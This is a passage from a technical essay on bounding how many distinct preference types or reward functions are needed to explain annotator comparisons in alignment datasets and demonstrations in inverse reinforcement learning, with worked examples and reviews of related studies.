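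We can draw each judgment as an arrow from the preferred response to the other. A ranking can explain a group's pooled comparisons if the arrows contain no cycle. In that case, some response has no arrow pointing to it, so we can rank it first, remove it and repeat with the rest. The minimum type count is therefore the smallest number of groups for which no group's arrows contain a cycle.

An analyst can bound the number of types in the same way as for the Danish households, but checking for cycles instead of GARP violations. Two annotators conflict if their pooled comparisons contain a cycle. The size of any set of mutually conflicting annotators is a lower bound, and greedy grouping gives an upper bound. If the bounds differ, cycles that involve three or more people may raise the lower bound.

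Suppose six annotators each make two comparisons among responses a, b, c and d to one prompt.

| Annotator | First judgment | Second judgment | Conflicts with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kai | a over b | d over a | Nora, Omar, Pia |
| Lena | b over c | d over c | Nora, Omar |
| Max | c over a | d over c | Nora, Omar |
| Nora | c over b | b over d | Kai, Lena, Max |
| Omar | c over b | a over d | Kai, Lena, Max |
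| Pia | b over a | c over a | Kai |

Three of the seven conflicts are between people who never judged the same pair. For example, Nora prefers b to d, while Kai prefers d to a and a to b, which completes a cycle.

No three of these people all conflict with one another, so the lower bound is 2. Greedy grouping in alphabetical order produces the three groups {Kai, Lena}, {Max, Pia} and {Nora, Omar}.

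Nora conflicts with Kai, Lena and Max, so if there were only two groups, those three would have to share one. But Kai prefers a to b, Lena prefers b to c, and Max prefers c to a, which forms a cycle, so they cannot all share a group. The count is therefore 3, although two colours are enough for the conflict graph.

For a larger file, the analyst could add such cycles to the integer programme for colouring a graph. If $S$ is a set of annotators whose judgments together form a cycle, then for every group $g$

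$$\sum_{i \in S} x_{ig} \le |S| - 1,$$

where $x_{ig}$ is 1 if person $i$ is in group $g$. There may be too many such sets to list in advance, but the solver can add a constraint whenever its current answer contains a cycle.

No study appears to have published a count of this kind for an alignment dataset. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes revealed-preference tests in AI alignment research, but they examine the choices of language models, not annotators. The procedure above and the calculations below are derived from the definitions, and nobody seems to have tried them on real annotators.

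### Why the usual datasets have little to count

Three well-known datasets show the difficulty. Anthropic's HH dataset contains comparisons of responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. PRISM contains conversations between language models and 1,500 people from 75 countries. Community Alignment, which researchers at Meta collected, covers five countries. The table gives figures for all three from *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025).

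| | HH | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Median comparisons per annotator | Unknown | 19 | 67 |
| Annotators per prompt | 1 | 1 | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |

HH is unsuitable because it does not include annotator data for individual comparisons, as Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026) point out in *MixDPO*. An analyst can therefore only treat the comparisons as anonymous.

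PRISM identifies its annotators, but they wrote their own prompts. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) lists 26,673 different messages, almost one for every comparison. Participants scored the responses on a slider from 1 to 100, and scores given side by side cannot form a cycle. Participants compared only responses to the same prompt, so every chain of judgments stays within one prompt and, apart from a few repeated messages, within one person. The minimum type count for PRISM is therefore 1, or close to it, whatever the participants preferred. The same problem arises in household data when all households face the same prices.

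In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of the 2,582 shared prompts, choosing one of the same four responses. A choice ranks one response above the other three, so two people who chose differently conflict directly. In a consistent group, everyone who judged a given prompt must therefore have chosen the same response. Longer cycles add no further constraints, so for these prompts the chromatic number of the conflict graph is exactly the minimum number of types. But if exactly ten people had judged each prompt, fewer than 2% of pairs of annotators would have judged a prompt in common, and only those pairs could conflict.

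More overlap creates the opposite problem. Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people, each of whom saw 20 of the same 60 prompts, with four fixed responses to each. Two participants would share about seven prompts on average. If they had an even chance of agreeing on each, they would agree on all seven less than 1% of the time, and a single disagreement is enough to put them in different types. The count would then be in the thousands.

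Both problems arise because a type consists of a separate ranking for every prompt. This definition doesn't link a person's taste in travel advice to their taste in condolence messages, so annotators who judge different prompts can always share a type, and those who judge many of the same prompts hardly ever can.

An analyst could connect the prompts by treating the models as the options instead of their responses. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 PRISM participants back to talk to four models in each of four kinds of conversation, and to rank the models each time. There are only 24 ways to rank four models, so one kind of conversation can never require more than 24 types, and 530 people ranking at random would almost certainly produce all 24. Requiring the same ranking in all four conversations is too strict, because anyone who preferred one model for emotional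 support and another for politics would contradict themselves. (Two of the four models were also personalised, so participants were not ranking exactly the same options.)

### Linking prompts with a linear reward

Another way to connect prompts is to assume that people value the same features in every response. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the usual form of this assumption. A language model turns a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ into a list of $d$ numbers, $\phi(x, y)$, and the reward is a weighted sum of them:

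$$r(x, y) = \eta^\top \phi(x, y).$$

Someone with weights $\eta$ prefers $y$ to $y'$ if $\eta^\top z > 0$, where $z = \phi(x, y) - \phi(x, y')$ is the difference between the features of the two responses. The weights $\eta$ are a point in $d$-dimensional space, and only the weights in one half-space would explain a given comparison. A group can share a type if the half-spaces for all its comparisons have a point in common.

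To find out, the analyst solves a linear programme, looking for an $\eta$ that satisfies

$$\eta^\top z_i \ge 1$$

for every comparison $i$. Requiring at least 1 instead of just a positive number makes no difference, because multiplying all the weights by the same positive number leaves every preference unchanged. In the procedure for bounding the count, this test replaces each check for cycles. Rawat describes a voting rule that solves similar programmes to find out which rankings a linear reward can produce.

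For example, suppose there are two features, detail and warmth, and three annotators judge three different prompts:

- Kai prefers a response with two more units of detail and one less of warmth, so $z = (2, -1)$.
- Lena prefers a response with one less unit of detail and two more of warmth, so $z = (-1, 2)$.
- Max prefers a response with one less unit of each, so $z = (-1, -1)$.

Any two of the annotators can share weights. Kai and Lena could both value detail and warmth equally, Kai and Max could both dislike warmth and be indifferent to detail, and Lena and Max could both dislike detail and be indifferent to warmth. But no single set of weights fits all three, because their differences add up to $(0, 0)$ and adding the three inequalities would give $0 > 0$. The three annotators therefore need two types, even though they never judged the same prompt.

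The half-spaces have no common point exactly when some weighted sum of the differences is zero, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. The differences around a cycle of responses always add up to zero, so the test detects every cycle, and the count under linear rewards is never lower than the count for rankings. The test also detects contradictions between prompts.

### The cost of many features

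Under a linear reward, choices on one prompt constrain choices on another only if there are few features relative to comparisons. With $d$ features, a single reward fits any $d$ comparisons whose feature differences $z_i$ are linearly independent, whatever people chose, because the $d$ equations $\eta^\top z_i = 1$ in $d$ unknowns always have a solution.

A formula Cover published in 1965 extends this result to larger numbers of comparisons. The weights that make someone indifferent in comparison $i$ form a flat boundary through the origin. The boundaries for $n$ comparisons cut the space of weights into regions, and all the weights in a region give the same $n$ answers. The number of regions, $C(n, d)$, is therefore the number of different sets of answers that a single reward could produce.

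One more boundary splits each region it passes through. The regions it passes through leave their outlines on the new boundary, which has $d - 1$ dimensions, so there are $C(n, d-1)$ of them. This gives

$$C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d-1),$$

and the solution is

$$C(n, d) = 2 \sum_{k=0}^{d-1} \binom{n-1}{k}.$$

The formula assumes that the differences are in general position, meaning that any $d$ of them are linearly independent.

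If annotators answer at random, all $2^n$ sets of answers are equally likely. The chance that one reward fits is $C(n, d)/2^n$, which equals the chance of getting at most $d - 1$ heads in $n - 1$ coin tosses. With $2d$ comparisons there are $2d - 1$ tosses, and at most $d - 1$ heads means fewer heads than tails, so the chance is exactly one half.

Researchers often extract features with all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small language model that turns a text into 384 numbers. The table shows how often one linear reward would fit completely random answers when $d = 384$.

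| Random comparisons | Chance that one reward fits them all |
|---|---|
| 384 | 100% |
| 700 | 99.5% |
| 768 | 50% |
| 800 | 13% |
| 850 | 0.2% |

Larger models have many more features. Suppose 1,500 annotators each make 20 comparisons. With 384 features, any 19 annotators can share a type, because together they make only 380 comparisons, fewer than the number of features. Dividing all 1,500 into groups of at most 19 gives 79 groups, so the count of types cannot exceed 79, even if every annotator chooses at random. The next table shows the same calculation for two of the models whose dimensions Liu and colleagues list.

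| Source of the features | Number of features | Annotators who can always share a type | Highest possible count |
|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 384 | 19 | 79 |
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 204 | 8 |
| GPT-3 | 12,288 | 614 | 3 |

A developer who used GPT-3's features and found three types would have learned nothing about the annotators. Reward models are usually even more flexible, because developers train the whole network, not just the final weights.

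### Do richer features hide disagreement or expose it?

Adding features can never raise the count under linear rewards, because a reward can give a new feature zero weight. Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026), in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, conclude that richer features expose more disagreement, but under different assumptions. They pool all the annotators and let the reward be any function of the features, not just a weighted sum. The only restriction is that responses with identical features get the same reward.

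They prove that the reward's excess prediction loss is the sum of two terms. One measures the information lost when the features fail to distinguish responses. The other, which they call the agreement cost, measures how far the remaining preferences are from fitting any single reward.

In their example, two-thirds of annotators prefer response 1 to 2, two-thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two-thirds prefer 3 to 1. If the features do not distinguish 1 from 3, the reward must give them the same score, which hides the cycle. If the features distinguish all three responses, the cycle is visible and no reward can fit it. By symmetry, the best reward gives all three responses the same score with either set of features, so richer features here move the loss from one term to the other without changing the total.

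Dong and colleagues tested the result on synthetic data, joke ratings, sushi rankings and judgments of chatbot answers. As the number of dimensions rose, the information loss fell and the agreement cost grew, and their total was often lowest at an intermediate number. Richer features alone cannot explain that minimum. If each set of features refines the one before, it can reproduce any reward the earlier set allowed, so the lowest achievable total never rises. Imperfect fitting may explain the minimum instead.

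The danger in counting types is still having too many features. A linear reward with thousands of features can distinguish all the responses and yet leave the count with almost no power. Dong and colleagues show how coarse features can hide disagreement by merging responses that people disagree about.

### Annotators who contradict themselves

The count so far assumes that annotators never make mistakes. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for cases where the same person had scored two similar prompts or the responses to them. They used all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to measure similarity, and called two scores inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent. In PluriHarms, a dataset in which people rate how harmful prompts are, 240 of 673 pairs (36%) were inconsistent.

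Both percentages include differences that may be reasonable. In 71 of the 136 inconsistent PRISM pairs, the person was scoring a different response the second time. In PluriHarms, 392 of the 673 pairs of scores were for prompts that the researchers judged to differ in harmfulness.

The remaining cases are harder to explain. One PRISM participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Among the 281 PluriHarms pairs that the researchers considered equivalent, 29% of the scores differed by more than 15 points and 17% by more than 30. One person scored the harm of a request for help overriding a reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

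Someone who feels more generous the second time may raise every score and keep the same ranking, so a changed score does not necessarily mean a reversed comparison. PRISM-X provides more direct evidence, because participants rated and ranked the same four conversations in the same session. Kirk and colleagues converted each participant's ratings into a ranking and compared it with the participant's explicit ranking. The two rankings had the same favourite 68.8% of the time. Their average rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.57, which means about 21% of pairs were in opposite orders, ignoring ties.

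Errors this frequent would make an exact count unreliable. If two annotators with identical tastes disagreed with each other as often as these participants disagreed with themselves, they would conflict on at least one of ten shared comparisons about 91% of the time.

The count therefore has to allow some errors, for example by adding a penalty for each type, as Liang does. The analyst gives each group a ranking and counts the judgments that contradict it. The six annotators made 12 judgments in total. The table shows the result when the penalty for each type equals the penalty for two errors.

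| Types | Fewest judgments left unexplained | Total cost, in errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 |
| 3 | 0 | 6 |

The rule selects two types. The third type was needed only to explain one judgment by Kai, Lena or Max, and that judgment could easily have been a slip.

Removing the least consistent annotators could also remove a type. In PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent annotators gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Leaving out the least consistent changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Some of these annotators may have a more permissive standard of harm that they apply carelessly, and a count that excludes them could miss that type.

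### Data that would make a count informative

A useful dataset would identify annotators and include judgments from many of them on the same responses to the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues' survey of 15,000 people comes close. It would be more informative if participants ranked all four responses instead of choosing one, because a full ranking orders six pairs of responses and a single choice orders only three.

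The responses also have to differ in ways that people disagree about. If every response to a question about grief is secular, religious and secular annotators may choose the same one. Their choices cannot conflict, just as shoppers' choices cannot conflict when their budgets do not cross. Zhang and colleagues sampled sets of four responses from 21 models, using everyday prompts. On average, 15% of the sets included a response that expressed traditional values. When they instead asked a model to write four responses representing diverse values, the share rose to 60%.

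If the analyst assumes a linear reward, the comparisons must far outnumber the features. The survey's 60 prompts, with four responses each, provide at most 180 linearly independent differences. A linear reward with 384 features could therefore produce any combination of rankings across the 60 prompts, so assuming linearity would add no constraint.

A few hand-coded features would connect the prompts, but they could also create false types. For many prompts, Zhang and colleagues coded responses as 0 for traditional, 0.5 for balanced and 1 for secular. A reward that is linear in this code can never rank the balanced response first. Anyone who prefers balance would seem to contradict themselves unless the analyst added a feature for it.

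The dataset should also repeat some questions so that the analyst can estimate the error rate. Repetition is rare in existing data. Aiyer and Shao (2026) note in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?* that an early dataset from the model-comparison site LM Arena had 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. They study a different problem, ranking models by their average value to people with different preferences. One comparison per person can be too few for this, however many people take part, but the number of repetitions needed grows only with the logarithm of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference in average value between two models. Their result assumes that each repeated answer is independent.

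Finally, the analyst needs a benchmark for the count. One option is to shuffle the answers to each question among the people who answered it, count again, and repeat this many times. Shuffling preserves how many people gave each answer and which questions each person answered, but breaks any link between one person's answers to different questions. If everyone had the same preference and made independent errors at the same rate, the real count would look like a typical shuffled one. A much lower real count would be evidence that the same people tend to agree with one another across questions.

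## Demonstrations: how many reward functions are needed

Besides asking people to compare responses, developers can watch people perform a task and infer what they were trying to achieve. In inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an analyst looks for a reward function that the recorded behaviour maximises. A reward function explains a demonstrator's behaviour as a preference explains a shopper's choices, so with several demonstrators we can ask how few reward functions would explain all their behaviour.

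### The feasible reward set

IRL usually describes a task as a set of states, such as positions in a maze, and a set of actions. The current state and the action determine the probabilities of the next state. A reward function $r$ assigns a number to each pair of state and action, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1.

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterised the set of all rewards under which a given behaviour is optimal, now called the feasible reward set. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2025), in *Reward Compatibility*, point out that even knowing a demonstrator's behaviour exactly is not enough to tell which reward in the set is the true one.

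Let $d_i(s,a)$ be the discounted share of time that demonstrator $i$ spends in state $s$ taking action $a$. The reward that $i$ collects is then proportional to $r \cdot d_i$, the sum of $r(s,a)\,d_i(s,a)$ over all states and actions. The feasible reward set is

$$R_i = \{\, r : r \cdot d_i \ge r \cdot d \ \text{ for every achievable } d \,\}.$$

There are far too many possible behaviours to compare one by one. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use an equivalent condition that avoids this. A reward is in $R_i$ if we can find a value $v(s)$ for each state such that

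$$v(s) \ge r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

for every state and action, and the average value of the starting states, multiplied by $1-\gamma$, equals $r \cdot d_i$. The inequalities ensure that nobody could earn more than $v$, and the equation means that the demonstrator earned that much.

These conditions are linear in $r$ and $v$, so checking whether a single $r$ satisfies them for every demonstrator in a group is as easy as checking Afriat's inequalities for a group of shoppers. The minimum type count is the smallest number of rewards such that every demonstrator's feasible set contains at least one of them.

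### A constant reward explains everything

A constant reward function, which gives every action in every state the same reward, makes all behaviour optimal. It is in every feasible set, so the minimum type count is always 1.

Normalising the rewards does not solve the problem. Kim and colleagues require rewards to be non-negative and sum to one, which excludes a reward of zero everywhere. But a reward of $1/N$ for each of the $N$ state-action pairs still satisfies both conditions.

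Excluding constant rewards would not help either, because some rewards that vary from state to state also make all behaviour optimal. For any numbers $v(s)$, this is true of the reward $v(s) - \gamma v(s')$ for moving from $s$ to $s'$. When we add up the discounted rewards along a path, the second part of each reward cancels the first part of the next, leaving only $v$ at the starting state. All paths from the same state therefore earn the same total. We can make these rewards non-negative and sum to one by adding a constant and rescaling.

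Krishnamurthy (2025) notes in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* that, for shoppers, assuming more is better rules out a constant utility. Demonstrations in a maze or a kitchen have no obvious equivalent of "more", so it is unclear how to rule out a constant reward in the same way.

### Requiring a margin

One solution is to require each demonstrator's behaviour to beat some alternative by at least a margin $m$. The rewards must also have upper and lower limits, because otherwise multiplying them all by 100 would turn a tiny margin into a large one. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) add an upper limit for this reason when presenting Ng and Russell's method.

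Suppose three people steer the same robot, which can tidy one room at a time. The first always sends it to the kitchen, the second to the hall and the third to the study. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the alternative is a robot that picks a room at random.

| Margin required | Fewest rewards | Rewards that achieve it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | All rooms equally good |
| Above 0, up to 1/3 | 2 | One that values the kitchen and hall, one that values the study |
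| Above 1/3, up to 2/3 | 3 | A separate reward for each room |
| Above 2/3 | None fits | |

If the reward is 1 for the kitchen and the hall and 0 for the study, the first two people behave optimally. They earn 1 each time and the random robot averages 2/3, so the margin is 1/3. If the reward is 1 for the kitchen and 0 for the other rooms, the first person's margin rises to 2/3, the largest that any reward allows.

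The count now depends on $m$, which the behaviour does not determine. Requiring a margin also assumes that every demonstrator would lose at least that much by switching to the alternative. If the first person only slightly prefers a tidy kitchen, the margin may exclude their true reward, and the count may no longer be a lower bound on the true number of types.

The choice of alternative matters too. Kim and colleagues choose one reward from the feasible set by maximising the gap between the average demonstrator and a baseline policy that they know or assume to be much worse, such as a language model before fine-tuning. Ng and Russell's heuristic, as Martin describes it in *Lecture6 IRL*, maximises the gap between the best action and the second best. If sharing a type required such a gap, two people who took different actions in the same state could never share a reward, because each action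 would have to be strictly better than the other. The count for people in the same environment would then be the number of different behaviours.

### Drivers who weigh time against tolls

Another solution is to assume that the reward depends on a few features. Suppose drivers want to minimise

$$w \times \text{minutes} + (1-w) \times \text{toll},$$

where $w$ is between 0 and 1 and may differ between drivers. One driver takes a route that lasts 20 minutes and has a toll of 6, instead of a free route that lasts 32 minutes. This choice is optimal if $20w + 6(1-w) \le 32w$, or $w \ge 1/3$. In other words, the driver values a minute at 0.5 or more.

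In general, a driver who pays a toll of $t$ to save $m$ minutes has a $w$ of at least $t/(t+m)$, and one who refuses has a $w$ of at most that amount. The table shows what four other drivers did.

| Driver | Paid | Refused to pay | Possible values of $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | | 3 to save 7 minutes | 0 to 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 to save 8 minutes | 5 to save 5 minutes | 0.2 to 0.5 |
| 3 | 9 to save 11 minutes | 7 to save 3 minutes | 0.45 to 0.7 |
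| 4 | 6 to save 4 minutes | | 0.6 to 1 |

The minimum number of types is 2. A reward with $w = 0.3$ explains drivers 1 and 2, and a reward with $w = 0.7$ explains drivers 3 and 4. No single reward explains all four drivers, because the intervals for drivers 1 and 3 do not overlap.

To find these values, we take the interval that ends first and choose its upper end, here 0.3. Any other value that explains driver 1 is lower and explains no driver that 0.3 doesn't. We then remove every driver that 0.3 explains and repeat with the rest. This always gives the minimum, because the intervals whose upper ends we choose never overlap, so each needs its own value. Grouping drivers in an arbitrary order can give too many types, as it did with the milk households.

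The example is informative only if at least one driver makes two choices. If each driver had made only one choice, two types would always have been enough. A driver who cares only about tolls ($w = 0$) would refuse every toll, and one who cares only about time ($w = 1$) would pay every toll. Two types were also enough for anonymous comparisons, where a ranking and its reverse explained every choice.

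The constant-reward problem does not arise here because no value of $w$ makes all the routes equally good. This depends on the weights being non-zero. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) notes that a reward of zero explains any behaviour even when rewards are linear in the features. Avoiding the problem also depends on the features varying across routes. Suppose the analyst adds the number of traffic lights as a third feature, and all the routes in the data have four. A driver who cared only about traffic lights would be indifferent between all the routes, and the count would fall back to 1.

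### Why more features make counting harder

When only one number, $w$, is unknown, a group of drivers can share a reward if every two of them can. This can fail when more than one weight is unknown. For example, any two of the annotators Kai, Lena and Max could share weights for detail and warmth, but all three could not.

The number of rewards to consider also grows quickly with the number of features. A thousand choices between two routes divide the possible values of $w$ into at most 1,001 pieces, and all the values inside a piece explain the same choices. With ten features and weights of either sign, Cover's formula gives about $5 \times 10^{21}$ pieces.

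Amaldi and Mattavelli (2002), in *The MIN PFS problem and piecewise linear model estimation*, study the closely related problem of dividing a linear system that has no solution into the fewest parts that each have one. Counting types has this form when each demonstrator's behaviour amounts to an equation. For example, a driver who takes each of two routes on different days must find them equally good. Amaldi and Mattavelli report that the problem is NP-hard, and that even approximating the minimum within any factor below 3/2 is NP-hard.

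Engineers nevertheless use this problem to fit models made of several linear pieces. A method by Bemporad, Garulli and colleagues solves it to sort the data points into pieces and estimate the number of pieces at the same time. The analyst sets a limit on the error, and a looser limit gives a simpler model with a worse fit. Similarly, a looser limit on how far each demonstrator may fall short of the optimum would give fewer types and a worse fit.

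### Demonstrators who share a goal but not a skill

People who want the same thing may behave differently because some know less. Kim and colleagues therefore give each demonstrator a tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ and accept a reward if the demonstrator's behaviour is within $\varepsilon_i$ of optimal under it. The accepted rewards form that demonstrator's feasible set. They assume that everyone has the same goal and intersect the feasible sets to learn what it is. Adding a demonstrator can't enlarge the intersection.

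The researchers tested this on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. All the demonstrators wanted to reach the same corner, but each knew about only one portal. The researchers judged a recovered reward by calculating how far the truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best behaviour under that reward. The average shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with twenty. With maximum-entropy IRL, a standard method that fits a probability model to the pooled behaviour, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550.

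Someone who ignores a useful portal is not behaving optimally for the goal that all twenty share. A count with no tolerance could therefore split the twenty into several types, just as mistakes create extra types among shoppers. But adding a tolerance of $\varepsilon$ makes the constant-reward problem worse, because any reward under which the best and worst behaviours differ by less than $\varepsilon$ then explains everyone, even if it isn't constant.

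Choosing the tolerance requires outside knowledge of how skilled the demonstrators are. Kim and colleagues suggest treating an unknown tolerance as a setting to tune, starting with a mild value and tightening it while monitoring performance. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts* (Poiani, Curti and colleagues, 2024) studies the case where one demonstrator is known to be optimal and shows that adding less skilled ones can shrink the set of compatible rewards considerably.

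Lazzati and colleagues prove that, without extra assumptions, no method can efficiently estimate the feasible reward set when there are very many states. They propose measuring a given reward's compatibility with a demonstration by how far the demonstrator falls short of optimal behaviour under that reward. This is feasible in some large tasks where rewards and transitions are linear in known features. An analyst with a list of candidate rewards could test each one on every demonstrator and look for the fewest that cover everyone. That number would be an upper bound, because adding rewards to the list might reduce it. The list would have to exclude constant rewards and any others that make all behaviour equally good.

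### Agents that face changing constraints

Some demonstrations resemble shopping closely enough for Afriat's theorem to apply directly. *Identifying Cognitive Radars* (Krishnamurthy, Angley and colleagues, 2020) uses the theorem to test whether an adversary's radar is maximising a utility function. The test is based on how the radar responds to targets whose movements the observer controls.

In one application, a radar divides its time between several drones. The quantities are the shares of time each drone gets. A drone's "price" is a measure of how precisely the radar can already predict its movements, and the drone's operators can change this price by manoeuvring. The radar's budget is a limit on total precision. If the radar's responses to a series of manoeuvres violate GARP, no utility function that increases with the time spent on each drone can explain them.

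Testing pooled responses from several radars would show whether the radars could share a utility function, and grouping them as Crawford and Pendakur grouped households would give a count of types. Krishnamurthy instead asks whether several radars are coordinating, and allows each one its own utility function.

Unlike a pure count of rewards, this approach assumes that the agent always wants more, that the analyst knows the agent's budget, and that each response is a separate choice rather than a step in a longer plan. Krishnamurthy describes Forges and Minelli's version of Afriat's theorem, which allows curved budgets, although the utility function it constructs may not be concave.

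In return, a constant utility is no longer allowed, so the data can reject a shared preference. The observer can also increase the test's power by choosing manoeuvres that make the budgets cross, whereas in ordinary IRL the analyst has to accept whatever situations the demonstrators faced.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues point out that noisy measurements can produce violations even if a radar is maximising utility. Their statistical test limits how often this leads to a false rejection, and they choose manoeuvres that make the test less likely to miss a radar that isn't maximising anything. A count of types would need a similar correction to avoid treating noise as a second utility function. Deliberate concealment is harder to correct for. Krishnamurthy shows how a radar could hide its utility by accepting slightly worse performance, so that its responses only just pass Afriat's test.

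### Clustering by inverse optimisation

In inverse optimisation, a field close to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), an analyst infers the objective behind a decision from the decision and its constraints. Shahmoradi and Lee (2021) use it in *Optimality-Based Clustering* to group people by their objectives instead of by how similar their decisions are.

In their example, three people choose amounts of two goods. The first two can have at most 1.5 of good 1 and 1 of good 2, while the third can have up to 2.5 of each. The table shows their choices.

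| Person | Good 1 (limit) | Good 2 (limit) | Objective that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 (1.5) | 1.2 (1) | As much of good 2 as possible |
| 2 | 1.5 (1.5) | 0.6 (1) | As much of good 1 as possible |
| 3 | 2.5 (2.5) | 0.3 (2.5) | As much of good 1 as possible |

Ordinary clustering groups persons 1 and 2 because their amounts are closest, while Shahmoradi and Lee's method groups persons 2 and 3 because both took all they could of good 1 but not of good 2. Person 1's choice slightly exceeds the limit for good 2, so no objective makes it exactly optimal. The method allows for such errors by using the distance to the nearest optimal choice.

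Shahmoradi and Lee exclude an objective of zero by requiring the absolute values of its weights to sum to one. This is enough here because people's options vary in every direction, so only a zero linear objective would make all of them equally good. But many options may still tie for best. If person 1 cares only about good 2, taking none of good 1 is as good as taking 1.2 units. Shahmoradi and Lee's main model therefore minimises the distance from each person's choice to the furthest optimal choice. Counting types with this measure would mean assuming that people's objectives predict their choices closely, whereas a pure bound allows any number of ties.

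Shahmoradi and Lee tested the model on simulated groups of 30 to 130 people, with three or five clusters. The largest distance for any person averaged between 1.5 and 2.1, compared with 9.5 to 19.4 for simpler methods that handled the clustering and the objectives separately. When everyone had the same constraints, clustering the decisions first worked about as well as the full model, as expected if similar decisions then reflect similar objectives.

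Shahmoradi and Lee gave each simulated person a separate random objective and added noise to the resulting decisions. A small number of clusters can fit such data fairly closely because many different objectives lead to the same or similar decisions, so the good fit does not mean that the simulated people had only three or five objectives.

The analyst has to choose the number of clusters in advance, but the method could also be used to bound the number of types. For any number of clusters, Shahmoradi and Lee calculate a lower and an upper bound on the best achievable distance. Suppose an analyst will accept a distance of up to 2. If the lower bound for three clusters is above 2, three types are too few. If the upper bound for four clusters is below 2, four are enough. The calculation can be slow, as finding the upper bound took up to about 95 minutes.

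*You Are What You Eat* (Ahmadi, Dai and Ghobadi, 2022) applies a related method to diets recorded in an American survey, in order to recommend diets that people would like and that meet guidelines for reducing blood pressure. The method gives everyone the same dietary constraints and finds a linear objective and a recommended diet for each cluster. It can use the records of people who break the guidelines, and it has a solution for any number of clusters, including one. It therefore can't reject a single type unless the analyst also limits how far people's diets may be from the recommendation.

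### Methods that fix or infer the number of rewards

Multi-intention IRL infers reward functions from demonstrations by people with different goals. Early methods, starting with one by Babes and colleagues in 2011, require the analyst to choose the number of reward functions in advance. They alternate between estimating which reward function produced each demonstration and updating the reward functions.

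Many of these methods assume that people choose better actions more often, but not always. A common version is the Boltzmann model,

$$P(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')}},$$

where $Q(s,a)$ is the total reward the person can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$. This gets around the constant-reward problem. If all actions are equally good, the model predicts random choice, which fits purposeful behaviour badly. If someone takes the same one of five actions 100 times in a row, random choice gives this a probability of $0.2^{100}$. The model also allows for mistakes. But it assumes a particular relationship between the cost of a mistake and how often people make it, and if that relationship is wrong, the estimated number of types may be wrong too.

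Fixing the wrong number of groups in advance can make a method sort demonstrations much less accurately. Mone, Oliehoek and Siebert (2026), in *A Behavior-first approach to Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, trained three or six policies for each of five simulated robot tasks and tested whether different methods could sort the resulting demonstrations by policy. The table shows how well the groups matched the original policies, with 1 meaning a perfect match. The middle columns are for Ess-InfoGAIL, a leading method that needs the number of groups in advance. The last column is for the researchers' own method, which doesn't need it.

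| Task | Policies | Assuming 3 | Assuming 6 | Assuming 12 | Number inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 6 | 0.53 | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.84 |
| Pusher | 6 | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.62 | 1.00 |
| Walker | 3 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.34 | 0.78 |
| Hopper | 3 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.42 | 1.00 |
| HalfCheetah | 3 | 0.76 | 0.62 | 0.35 | 1.00 |

Ess-InfoGAIL did best on every task when it had the right number. Other methods infer the number along with the rewards. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2021) presents two algorithms that do this with neural networks, and its experiments also showed that underestimating and overestimating the number of intentions both matter. Unlike a pure bound, Bayesian methods of this kind need a prior belief about how readily new types appear. Mone and colleagues note that these methods are also often too slow for tasks with continuous movements.

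Mone and colleagues' method first groups demonstrations by how similar the movements are, then learns a reward for each group. On the Reacher task, in which a robot arm has to touch a target, it produced 12 groups from only six policies because it split each policy's demonstrations in two, depending on which way the elbow was bent.

The true reward in this task depends only on the distance between the fingertip and the target, so both elbow positions can be equally good. One reward can make several behaviours optimal, so the two positions could share a type if types were counted by reward. The 12 groups therefore represent different ways of moving rather than different goals. When the researchers combined the two rewards learned for each target, the result was closer to the true reward than either was alone, with the distance falling from 0.71 to 0.54 on a scale from 0 to 1.

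The methods so far give each demonstration a single reward, but an agent's goal can change partway through. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, use a small neural network to estimate which of several rewards an agent is pursuing at each step. They applied it to data from ten thirsty mice that spent seven hours in a labyrinth. With three rewards, the model identified periods of looking for water, returning home and exploring.

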